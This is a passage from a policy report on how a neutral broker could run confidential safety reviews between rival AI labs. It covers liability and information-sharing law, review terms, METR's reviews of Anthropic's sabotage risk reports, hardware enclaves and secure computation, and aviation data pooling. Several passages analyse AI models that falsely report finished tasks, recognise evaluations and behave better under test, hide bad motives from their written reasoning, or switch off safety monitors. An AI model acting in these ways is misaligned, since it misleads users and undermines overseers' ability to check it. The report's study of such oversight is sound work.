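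The rules of evidence only partly protect a lab that receives a safety warning from a rival. A plaintiff generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, but can use a warning that arrived before the accident to show that the lab had notice. The warning cannot by itself prove that the flaw was real. Lawyer–client privilege would not normally cover a technical message from a competitor. The sender also takes a risk, because the message is evidence that the sender knew about a technique that might work on its own model too. Using a broker could create another set of records for a court to demand.

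Refusing to receive warnings would not protect a lab from liability, because courts also consider what a company should have known, and a jury may judge deliberate ignorance harshly. A lab that investigated a warning promptly and recorded its reasons would be in a better position than one that ignored it. A law that made warnings unusable in court would weaken a lab's incentive to act on them, because it would reduce the threat of liability. A narrower law could protect companies from liability for sending and receiving warnings while leaving them responsible for what they did next.

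### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress took roughly that narrower approach to cyber threats. The 2015 Act lets companies share signs of attack, information about vulnerabilities and defensive measures with each other and with the government. It protects those exchanges from antitrust claims and limits liability for sharing. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains that the Act also exempts shared information from freedom-of-information requests and preserves legal privilege. The Act creates no duty to act on a warning, but it does not clearly shield a careless company from ordinary negligence claims.

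| | 2015 Act | Banks–Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Threats to computer systems and defences against them | Six AI security risks |
| Antitrust protection for sharing | Yes | Yes, if the companies prove good faith and an exclusive purpose |
| Antitrust protection for coordinated delay | No | Yes, after notice to the Justice Department |
| Limits on other liability for sharing | Yes | No |
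| Secrecy for what companies tell the government | Yes, for shared threat information | Only for notices of a planned delay |

Much AI safety information fits the 2015 Act poorly. An attempt to steal model weights from a company's servers is plainly a cyber threat, but a jailbreak that produces instructions for growing a virus does not obviously threaten any computer system. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, so it may not cover some distillation. It would almost certainly not cover evidence that a training method fails to make models honest.

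The Act's future is also uncertain. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods and let it lapse several times. On 8 December 2026, three days before it was due to expire again, the House introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend it, according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026). The House version of the defence bill would renew it through 2035, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), but the Senate version would not. Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul has tied his support for a long renewal to restrictions on the US cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of having threatened free speech.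 Paul is due to give up the chair of the responsible committee when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027.

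## How a broker would set the terms of a review

A review that satisfies both labs' lawyers can still fail if the labs never agreed what it was meant to decide. A broker would therefore write the terms before either lab hands anything over. The terms must specify the claim under review, the evidence each lab must supply, the tests, the standard for passing them, the reviewers, the timetable and the form of the verdict. If the terms leave any of these open, the lab that dislikes the result can argue about it afterwards.

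Suppose Lab A's AI agents run 400 experiments and find a training method that stops a model from deceiving users by saying it has finished a programming task when it has not. In Lab A's own tests, the rate of false reports falls from 20% to 2%. Lab A plans to use the method on its next model, which will do much of the lab's research. Lab B doubts the result because it suspects that the model has learned to recognise Lab A's tests and is as deceptive as before outside them. Both labs agree to take the question to a broker.

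### The claim

"The method removes a deceptive behaviour" might mean that false reports are rare in Lab A's tests, that they are rare in ordinary use, or that the method will also work on the next, larger model. Unless someone chooses one of these meanings, Lab A can defend the narrowest to the reviewers and advertise the broadest.

Vague wording caused trouble in one of the best-documented outside reviews of a lab's safety argument. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. One of the report's main claims was that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without human help, wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025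 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the claim did not make clear how complex a task had to be, so concealing a bad motive might be simple enough to fall outside it.

The broker could narrow Lab A's claim to one model, called M here, and to programming tasks that would take a person up to an hour. The claim should also cover how many tasks the model completes, because a model that always reports failure would never falsely report success but would be useless. A claim that the method works on larger models would be separate and would need its own experiments on models of several sizes.

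### The evidence

Lab A will want to submit its best experiment, but the reviewers need to see all 400. If a useless method has a one in 20 chance of looking good by luck, about 20 of 400 useless methods will look good. A reviewer who sees only the best experiment cannot tell whether its result was luck.

An outside reviewer can learn more by asking for more material, as METR did in its review. It saw an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of earlier test data and the internal evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 fell short of a danger threshold for autonomy. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or similar misbehaviour in its reasoning. A model penalised for this may learn not to state its motives, which would make its written reasoning a poor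 guide to them.

Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Asking a precise question and following up was enough to uncover the error, without any need to suspect dishonesty.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but only "mostly" agreed with two of the report's three main claims. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be pursuing bad aims without writing them down, though it considered this unlikely. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the issues.

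METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective computing power between earlier models and Opus 4. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to see whether their accounts matched. It managed one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistency. The method is sensible, but one interview is too small a sample, and METR's conclusion depended partly on Anthropic answering honestly.

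METR has continued this work in 2026. When it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages omitted from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the lab's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. In both cases an outsider reviewed one lab's claims, with no rival involved. When a rival doubts the claims, the broker should ask both labs for evidence, because Lab B may have tried something similar to Lab A's method and seen it fail, or seen it work and kept quiet.

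### The tests and the pass standard

The broker could take 300 test tasks from each lab and write another 400, because neither lab can be relied on to supply all the tests. Lab A's tests alone would not show whether Lab B's suspicion is right, and Lab B could choose the tasks on which the method is weakest and present the result as typical. The broker could show Lab A the other 700 tasks only after Lab A has handed over the final model.

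To check Lab B's suspicion, the broker could give the model each task twice, once as a tidy test and once as a messy request like one from a customer. The pass standard should apply only to the customer-style versions. If it applied to the average, a model that never lied in obvious tests but lied in 6% of the customer-style versions would score 3%. METR warned that a model might learn in training to recognise evaluations without ever mentioning them in its reasoning, so it may recognise even a customer-style task as a test without the reviewers realising.

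The labs also need to agree in advance on the highest acceptable rate of false reports. Otherwise, they will disagree about whether 5% is low enough. Lab A will say it has cut false reports by three quarters, and Lab B will say a model doing 10,000 tasks a day would still mislead people 500 times.

Suppose they settle on a limit of 3%. The number of tasks then matters a great deal. With 100 tasks and at most three false reports allowed, a method with a true rate of 4%, twice what Lab A claims, would pass 43% of the time by luck, and a method with a true rate of 2% would fail 14% of the time. With 1,000 tasks and a limit of 30, the worse method would pass only about 6% of the time and the better one would fail about 1% of the time. These figures assume that the tasks are independent, so a thousand slight variations on ten tasks would provide much weaker evidence.

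Someone must also decide what counts as a false report. Lab A's automatic grader might accept "this should now work" as honest when the model has not run the program, while Lab B's might count it as a lie. The broker could have both graders mark the same 200 old transcripts before the review starts. The labs could then agree on a definition before either knows which one will help it.

### The dispute over perplexity

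In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about which measure to use for limiting the capability of future models. A broker would face the same difficulty. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that labs compare their models by perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over *N* tokens is

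*L* = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p_N*)

and perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. Lower values mean better prediction. Pachocki suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the broader case for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted the limits to evolve and cited perplexity as a way to measure progress. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a way of saying "there are no limits". The criticism is harsh, but a limit does need a number and a condition for raising it, just as Lab A's test needs a pass standard.

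Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss reflects only the early stage of training, in which a model learns from text. It misses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve problems by receiving rewards.

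凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argued that labs could make their loss look worse without weakening their models. He argued too that a cap would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models depart from what people intend.

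Outside analysts have found some merit in both positions. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, ability still rose 52% as fast as among the best such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov is unsure about, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, favoured a cap but preferred other ways of slowing development. They agreed that labs could game perplexity, though less easily than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

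A simpler problem is that perplexity per token isn't directly comparable between labs. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so perplexity per token is lower even when two models predict the whole passage equally well. The difference is large compared with the limits under discussion. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear as the logarithm of perplexity falls from about 0.70 to 0.68. If that figure is per token, a lab could cross the whole range without improving its model, by using 3% more tokens for the same text (0.70 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 0.68). If per-token figures were compared without adjustment, Anthropic would reach any limit sooner than OpenAI.

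This could happen without either company acting in bad faith. A broker could put the losses in the same units by running both labs' models on the same unpublished text and dividing each model's loss by the number of characters. Loss would still not reflect reinforcement learning, so the broker would need a second measure, such as the finished model's ability, which Kaplan also recommends tracking. Anthropic's internal score would be an awkward choice because one of the two competitors designed it.

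### The reviewers

Lab B's researchers understand the subject and have a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them.

The US nuclear industry has used staff from one operator to review another's plants for more than 40 years. Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Teams of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other plants evaluate each plant roughly every two years. INPO grades the plants and keeps its reports confidential, but the operators' chief executives learn one another's grades, and the industry's insurer considers them when it sets premiums.

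Safety improved in the decades that followed. In 1980 the typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. Average output rose from below 60% of capacity to around 90%. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every operator belonged to it, leaving no comparison group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its supervision after the accident, and market reforms later gave owners more reason to keep their plants running.

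Joseph Rees gave INPO much of the credit in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the institute that emphasises pressure between chief executives. But INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The owner replaced its top managers only after the commission shut the plant in 1987, when inspectors learned that operators were sleeping on duty. Peer review can also miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither INPO's evaluators nor the government's inspectors had noticed.

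INPO's use of evaluators from other plants would not transfer easily to AI. The nuclear industry counts it as a benefit when evaluators take good practices home. In 1979 most utilities had regional monopolies, so a better-run plant in Ohio took no customers from one in Georgia. But a researcher who takes home Lab A's training method gives a competitor a trade secret. The broker could get some of the benefit of peer review at less risk by letting Lab B's researchers propose tests and question the results without seeing the method. Borrowing staff from a third lab would avoid Lab B's grudge, but those staff could still take the method back to their own lab.

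Independent scientists have less reason to misuse what they see, but few have trained a frontier model, and many have received grants or salaries from one of the labs. The broker's own staff can work under permanent secrecy rules and improve with each case, although a small organisation cannot employ a specialist in every method.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how often competent reviewers agree about research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions about AI safety. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the three proposals alone, then split into two pairs to discuss the proposals and revise their scores.

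Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Afterwards, Baig and colleagues compared the judgements of pairs who had discussed the proposals separately. Researchers agreed with the other pair 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time when only judgements held with strong confidence were counted. Discussion did not bring the pairs closer together in general, but it may have helped researchers work out which of their opinions deserved confidence.

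The finished benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they agreed 83% of the time. These are the easier cases, because the selection removed close calls and hesitant judgements. A dispute that reaches a broker is more likely to resemble the cases that were removed.

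TASTE concerns plans, whereas the reviewers of Lab A's method could rerun the experiments, which should make their judgments more reliable. They would still have to forecast whether the method will work on a larger model, which rerunning old experiments cannot settle. The broker should use several reviewers for such forecasts. If three people each picked the better answer 77% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority would pick it 87% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because researchers who read the same papers often make the same errors.

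AI reviewers did worse than people. Anthropic's Fable 5 chose the same proposal as the human researcher 60% of the time, and the other models Baig and colleagues tested did no better than chance, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

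The broker could still use AI systems to search the logs of 400 experiments for missing runs or coding errors, because a person can check each error they report. The broker should not rely only on Lab A's model, since it may overlook its own mistakes. A reasonable panel to decide the verdict would be two of the broker's staff and three independent scientists.

### The timetable and the verdict

METR's official review of Anthropic's report took about ten weeks, from 20 August 2025 to publication on 28 October, and the models were already in use. Lab A and Lab B should set a deadline for their review. Without one, Lab A could release its next model before the reviewers finish, or Lab B could keep the review open by asking for one more experiment. But the terms should not require Lab A to hold back the model until the verdict, because an agreement between rivals to delay a release carries the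 greatest antitrust risk.

Lab A may also improve its method during the review, which is good for safety but leaves the reviewers judging an outdated version. In early 2026, METR had to review two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and explain how its two reviews differed. The broker could fix one version for the main verdict and cover any later change in a short follow-up.

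The verdict should be hard for Lab A's press office to exaggerate. A single "pass" could lead to headlines saying that independent experts have confirmed Lab A's method is safe. METR avoided this in 2025 by judging each claim separately and distinguishing whether the reasoning was good, whether the evidence was adequate and whether METR agreed with the claim. The broker should also allow the answer "the evidence does not settle this", because researchers often disagree when they lack strong confidence, and a panel that had to choose yes or no would sometimes be guessing.

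The labs must also know who can edit the review's conclusions. In 2025 Anthropic had the right to check METR's review for confidential information before publication, and it made no changes. METR went further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies and gave them no right of approval. But METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

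A later case shows how redactions can make a review harder to check. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions, state that it had relied on redacted evidence and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers learned METR's conclusions but could check much less of its reasoning. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This would let evaluators see more but would not by itself make more of the evidence public.

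### Draft terms for the two labs

The broker would impose matching duties on Lab B. Otherwise a lab could use a review to inspect a competitor, or to occupy the competitor's staff for two months, without taking on any duties of its own.

| Term | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States that the method cuts false reports from 20% to about 2% on Model M, in programming tasks of up to an hour | States its doubt in a form that a test could refute: the rate stays above 3% when tasks look like ordinary work |
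| Evidence | Gives the broker logs of all 400 experiments and the model before and after training, and lets the broker choose staff to interview | Gives the broker all its experiments on similar methods, including any that support Lab A, and lets the broker choose staff to interview |
| Tests | Supplies 300 tasks and hands over the final model before seeing the rest | Supplies 300 tasks before seeing any results, and lets the broker run all 1,000 on one of its own models |
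| Pass standard | Withdraws the claim if Model M makes more than 30 false reports in the 1,000 customer-style tasks, or completes over two percentage points fewer tasks than before | Withdraws its objection if Model M meets both conditions |
| Reviewers | May object to a reviewer who has a conflict of interest; its staff answer questions but do not vote | Has the same right to object; its staff may question the results but do not vote or see the method |
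| Timetable | Supplies its material within two weeks and answers questions within five working days; the panel reports after eight weeks | Meets the same deadlines, and cannot add new objections after the fourth week |
| Verdict | May correct factual errors and request redactions, which the broker marks; quotes the verdict only in full | Has the same rights and the same duty to quote in full |

Running the same test on Lab B's model would show whether both labs have the problem, though not whether Lab A's method works. It would also make Lab B think harder before raising a weak objection. The broker would keep both labs' material to itself, and the terms would name someone to settle disputes over the panel's findings.

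Even with these duties, Lab A takes the larger risk, because it shares a valuable method while Lab B mainly shares its reasons for doubt. The broker could reduce the imbalance by giving Lab A the right to have one of Lab B's safety claims reviewed on the same terms within a year. Lab B would then have a reason to propose rules it would be willing to follow itself.

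## How a broker would receive and protect both labs' material

Lab A's method for reducing false reports is worth more while Lab B does not have it. Under the draft terms, however, the reviewers would study the method, and both labs would hand over records of their experiments and let the broker test their models. The broker would have to protect each lab's material from the other lab, from the broker's own staff, and from outside attackers such as criminals or foreign intelligence services. Each threat calls for different precautions. For example, encryption can keep a thief from reading a stolen disk, but it can't stop a reviewer who has the password.

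### From submission to deletion

The broker should hold as little as it can. Each lab would first label its material by how much harm a leak would do. Lab A's 300 test tasks could go on the broker's ordinary encrypted computers. Lab A's experiment logs show which ideas worked and which failed, so they belong on a computer without an internet connection. The model weights could stay on Lab A's premises or go into sealed hardware that the broker's staff cannot open. The broker should check the labels, because Lab A might mark an embarrassing log as highly sensitive just to limit who reads it.

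| Step | Protection against the rival | Protection against the broker's staff | Protection against outside attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by sensitivity | Marks what Lab B must never see | Limits the most valuable files to a few people | Keeps the weights off the broker's computers |
| Access rights | Lab B's staff cannot open Lab A's files | Each reviewer can open only the files they need | A stolen password opens only some files |
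| Logging | Helps to trace a secret that reaches Lab B | Deters browsing and helps to identify a leaker | May reveal a break-in, perhaps too late |
| Work on secure premises | Little | Makes it hard to copy files by phone, email or memory stick | Blocks attacks over the internet if the computers are offline |
| Release of results | Removes details of the method from Lab B's copy | A second person checks everything that leaves | Little |
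| Destruction | Little, because Lab B already has the report | Ends access to the files, though people still remember them | Leaves nothing to steal |

Lab A should be able to inspect the access log for its own files, but only after the verdict. If it learned during the review that three people had spent two days on experiment 212, it would know where they suspected a problem.

US patent cases offer a model for the secure premises. A company that must show its source code to a rival's lawyers often puts it on an offline computer in a locked room and limits how many pages they may print.

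Before the report goes out, someone who did not write it should check whether it reveals more than it needs to. For example, Lab B's engineers might be able to infer how the method works from a remark that it fails when the model cannot see its program's output. Labs care a great deal about this step. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish.

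Destruction is hard to prove because the broker can show that it wiped a disk, but not that nobody copied the files first. One partial answer is to fill a machine's memory with random data and then check that the machine can return it, which is possible only if the data has overwritten the old contents. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, mentions a proposal by Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND to use proofs of this kind to check what a data centre is doing. Such a proof covers only one machine, so it can't rule out a copy on another.

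Deletion also removes evidence that the labs might need if they later dispute the verdict. The broker could keep only a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. If a dispute arose, the lab would resubmit the original file and the broker would check that the hash still matched. The terms should therefore oblige both labs to keep their originals for a year or two.

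### What the technical methods can show

Four technical methods could reduce how far the labs have to trust the broker and each other.

| Method | What it hides | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface: reviewers send prompts and the lab returns answers | The weights, from the reviewers | How a model responds | Which model answered |
| Confidential computing: hardware keeps data sealed while processing it | The weights from the reviewers, and the tests from the lab | That a particular model took a particular test | Whether the test was any good |
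| Secure multi-party computation: several computers work out an answer from divided data | Each lab's data, from everyone else | The answer to an agreed calculation | Whether the labs supplied true data |
| Zero-knowledge proofs: a lab proves mathematically that it did a calculation correctly | The weights, from the reviewers | That a particular model gave particular answers | Whether the test was any good |

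A lab can read tests that are run through its interface. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that even if the lab signs a contract and promises not to record prompts, the prompts might still end up in later training by accident. They cite Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined.

Confidential computing avoids this by using an enclave, a sealed area inside a computer. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to make a private key for signing messages. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the company that owns the computer cannot read the data even if it examines the memory directly. When the enclave stops, the chip destroys the temporary key.

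The labs also need to know what software is running, because a program inside the enclave could leak their data. In a process called attestation, the chip calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads, then signs the results. Each lab compares these hashes with those of the software it agreed to and uploads its material only if they match. If the software is public, anyone can rebuild it and check the hashes.

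Lab A may want to hide the code that runs its model as well as the weights. If it does, the broker cannot tell whether that code copies the tests out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting a lab redact parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. If those functions can only do arithmetic on the model's numbers, the hidden code cannot send a file to Lab A.

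Even with confidential computing, both labs would have to trust the chip maker. The technology usually gives only limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. It is also typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

Secure multi-party computation does not need a special chip. Suppose the labs want to know the total number of times their AI agents switched off a safety monitor. Lab A counted 12 cases and Lab B counted 8. Lab A picks 45 at random and splits 12 into 45 and −33. Lab B splits 8 the same way, into −10 and 18. One computer receives 45 and −10 and adds them to get 35. Another receives −33 and 18 and gets −15. The two results add up to 20, but neither computer can work out either lab's count unless it sees what the other received. Running a large AI model this way takes vastly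 more computation than adding two numbers, so the method is better suited to small statistics.

A zero-knowledge proof could help if Lab B suspected that Lab A had given reviewers a safer model than the one it sells. Lab A would publish a hash of its model and attach to each answer a proof that the model with that hash produced it. Customers could demand the same proof to confirm that they were using the model the reviewers tested. Making these proofs has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computing than running the model, though researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years. Rerunning some of the prompts on a trusted copy and comparing the answers takes less computing. Even this is difficult, because adding the same numbers in a different order on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, can change the result.

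### Trials on real models

Trask and colleagues describe an early enclave trial that the non-profit OpenMined ran with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. It tested GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. The trial showed that the software worked, but it did not involve secrets from two organisations.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran three benchmarks on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, inside an Amazon enclave. The enclave had no GPU and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. The price of 100,000 tokens rose from $0.12 to $5.80. A little under half of that rise came from the slower processors, since the same work cost $2.61 on a machine with no GPU and no enclave. The rest came from the enclave, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with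 enclave features to cut the overhead to perhaps five times.

They also had to compress the model to fit the enclave's memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version. Attestation can prove which version was tested, but a safety result for a compressed model may not hold for the model customers use.

The most realistic trial came in November 2026, when Trask and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The benchmark consortium MLCommons supplied secret prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute contributed separate secret prompts about harmful content in Singapore.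 Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, citing Nvidia, and found that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than the hardware.

The trial still required the evaluators to trust Google. Some of the code that ran Gemini used Google's proprietary functions, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or restrict it to an approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also provided the cloud computers, and its services signed and checked the attestation. The prompts' owners therefore relied partly on the company they wanted to hide the prompts from. Many of the authors work at Google, but they disclose these weaknesses. A broker could use a cloud company with no stake in the review, though the largest providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all belong to the Forum.

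A stricter design would keep even the model's answers sealed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that would reveal only the final result to each side. This would protect the material well, but it could make errors impossible to find. In 2025, OpenAI staff read the answers from one evaluation and discovered that the company's automatic grader had treated Claude models unfairly. The broker should therefore let a few reviewers read a sample of the answers.

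### Rules for the people who see the material

Companies that plan to merge also need to examine each other's secrets while they are still competitors. They often appoint a clean team of outside consultants, lawyers or employees who have no part in pricing or sales. The team studies both companies' data and gives managers only its conclusions, such as how much closing a warehouse could save. Lawyers usually check the conclusions before managers see them.

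The broker's panel would work like a clean team in a merger, but its members would have to keep the secrets for longer because Labs A and B would still be rivals after the review. If a merger goes through, the two companies no longer need to hide anything from each other.

A cooling-off period would stop a reviewer from joining Lab B for some time after seeing Lab A's material. Under a similar US rule, an accounting firm cannot audit a listed company if the company's finance chief worked on the company's audit at that firm within the previous year. A launch date would lose its value within a year, but a good training method might not. The ban might also be unenforceable in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because the state voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. The broker could instead keep departing reviewers on full pay during a long notice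 period, but this would be expensive.

The broker as a whole has to serve both labs at once, but it could bar most of its staff from doing so. One team could handle Lab A's files and another Lab B's, so that only the panel saw both. People who ran tests on Lab B's model would not need to read Lab A's method.

The broker also needs rules about money. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them from inside. These organisations should also have no other significant business with the companies and take no payment that depends on their findings. A broker that followed these rules could charge both labs for the review, but could not also earn large consulting fees from Lab B.

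### How US airlines pool safety data

Airlines in the United States have shared sensitive safety data through a third party since October 2007, when the industry and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. Airlines submit digital flight data and safety reports from flight crews and maintenance staff, according to ASIAS. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, safeguards the data after names and other identifying details are removed. Its analysts combine the data with radar tracks, weather records and other sources.

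Each airline still owns the data it submits, and no other participant can open it directly, according to ASIAS. A board of government and industry representatives authorises each analysis. Airlines receive the findings and can compare their own record with an anonymous industry average. The programme's rules forbid using the data to punish anyone. In a recent research challenge, outside teams had to work in a designated computing environment and could use an airline's proprietary data only if the airline explicitly agreed, according to ASIAS.

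By about 2022, the 46 airlines taking part accounted for more than 99% of US airline operations, according to McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. More than 220 operators have now signed up, including helicopter and private aviation companies. One study investigated why cockpit systems gave pilots unnecessary warnings about hills, which could teach crews to ignore real ones. Another looked at why crews set the wing flaps wrongly for take-off. At Denver, an analysis of mid-air collision risk led to a new angled approach to one runway in 2022, according to ASIAS.

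Only a handful of airlines took part at the start, but the programme seems to have won the trust of more since then. The business aviation association NBAA partly credits MITRE, whose role as a trusted third party reassures operators with privacy concerns. In October 2026, the FAA also finalised an order that generally protects safety information from freedom-of-information requests when companies volunteer it through the government–industry safety team that ASIAS joined in 2024. The order excludes possible crimes, deliberate falsification and reckless conduct (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). A broker with ties to a government would probably need similar protection before labs would trust it with information about their failures.

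But collecting data does not ensure that anyone will notice a danger. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. In the preceding years, aeroplanes and helicopters in the area had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that ASIAS had access to these figures but had not actively monitored them. The airline was a member of ASIAS but could not see them. According to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), the programme's first estimates of close encounters after the collision conflicted with later ones.

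Helicopter operators were also largely unaware that their aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one of them changed its procedures after it found out. A broker that kept everything secret could similarly leave a lab unaware of a fault in its own model. If the broker found a fault in Lab B's files that Lab A's model probably shared, it should be able to warn Lab A without naming the source. However, Lab A would easily guess the source because only one other lab is involved.

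### Why the airline model does not transfer directly

An airline can receive an industry average without learning any other airline's figures because dozens of airlines contribute to it. With only two labs, a combined total reveals each lab's count to the other. If the broker publishes that the labs had 20 incidents in total, Lab A can subtract its own 12 and learn that Lab B had 8. Secure multi-party computation does not prevent this, because it protects the counts only while the computers are adding them, and Lab A still sees the total.

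Suppose instead that six labs had 60 incidents in total, 12 of them at Lab A. Lab A learns only that the other five had 48 between them. They might have had about ten each, or one might have had 44 and the others one each. Subtracting its own count from the total gives Lab A a single rival's figure only when there are two labs.

The broker would need to take some care even with six labs, because any five could pool their counts and subtract them from the total to find the sixth's. Revised totals could also reveal a lab's count. If the broker published a total of 52 for five labs and then a total of 60 for the same period when a sixth joined, everyone would know that the new lab had 8.

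The broker could publish a range instead of an exact figure. If it reported "11 to 30 incidents," Lab A would know only that Lab B had 18 or fewer. But the range would be too wide to show whether the problem had grown by half since the previous year.

The broker could also ask the labs for permission to share their data. CANSO (2024), an association of air traffic control organisations, lets members share their own data and anonymous group figures, but requires consent from the organisations concerned for anything else. Group figures can't be anonymous with only two labs, so the labs would have to rely on consent. Without consent, the broker could describe the kinds of incident it had seen and how to detect them, but leave out the numbers.

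ASIAS also has an easier job than the broker would. It looks for dangers across the whole aviation system and does not judge whether one airline's claim is true. Airlines mostly fly the same types of aircraft from the same few manufacturers, so a rival could learn little from a flight recording about why another airline makes more money, but a lab's experiment logs may describe its next product.

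### Why alignment research is harder to protect

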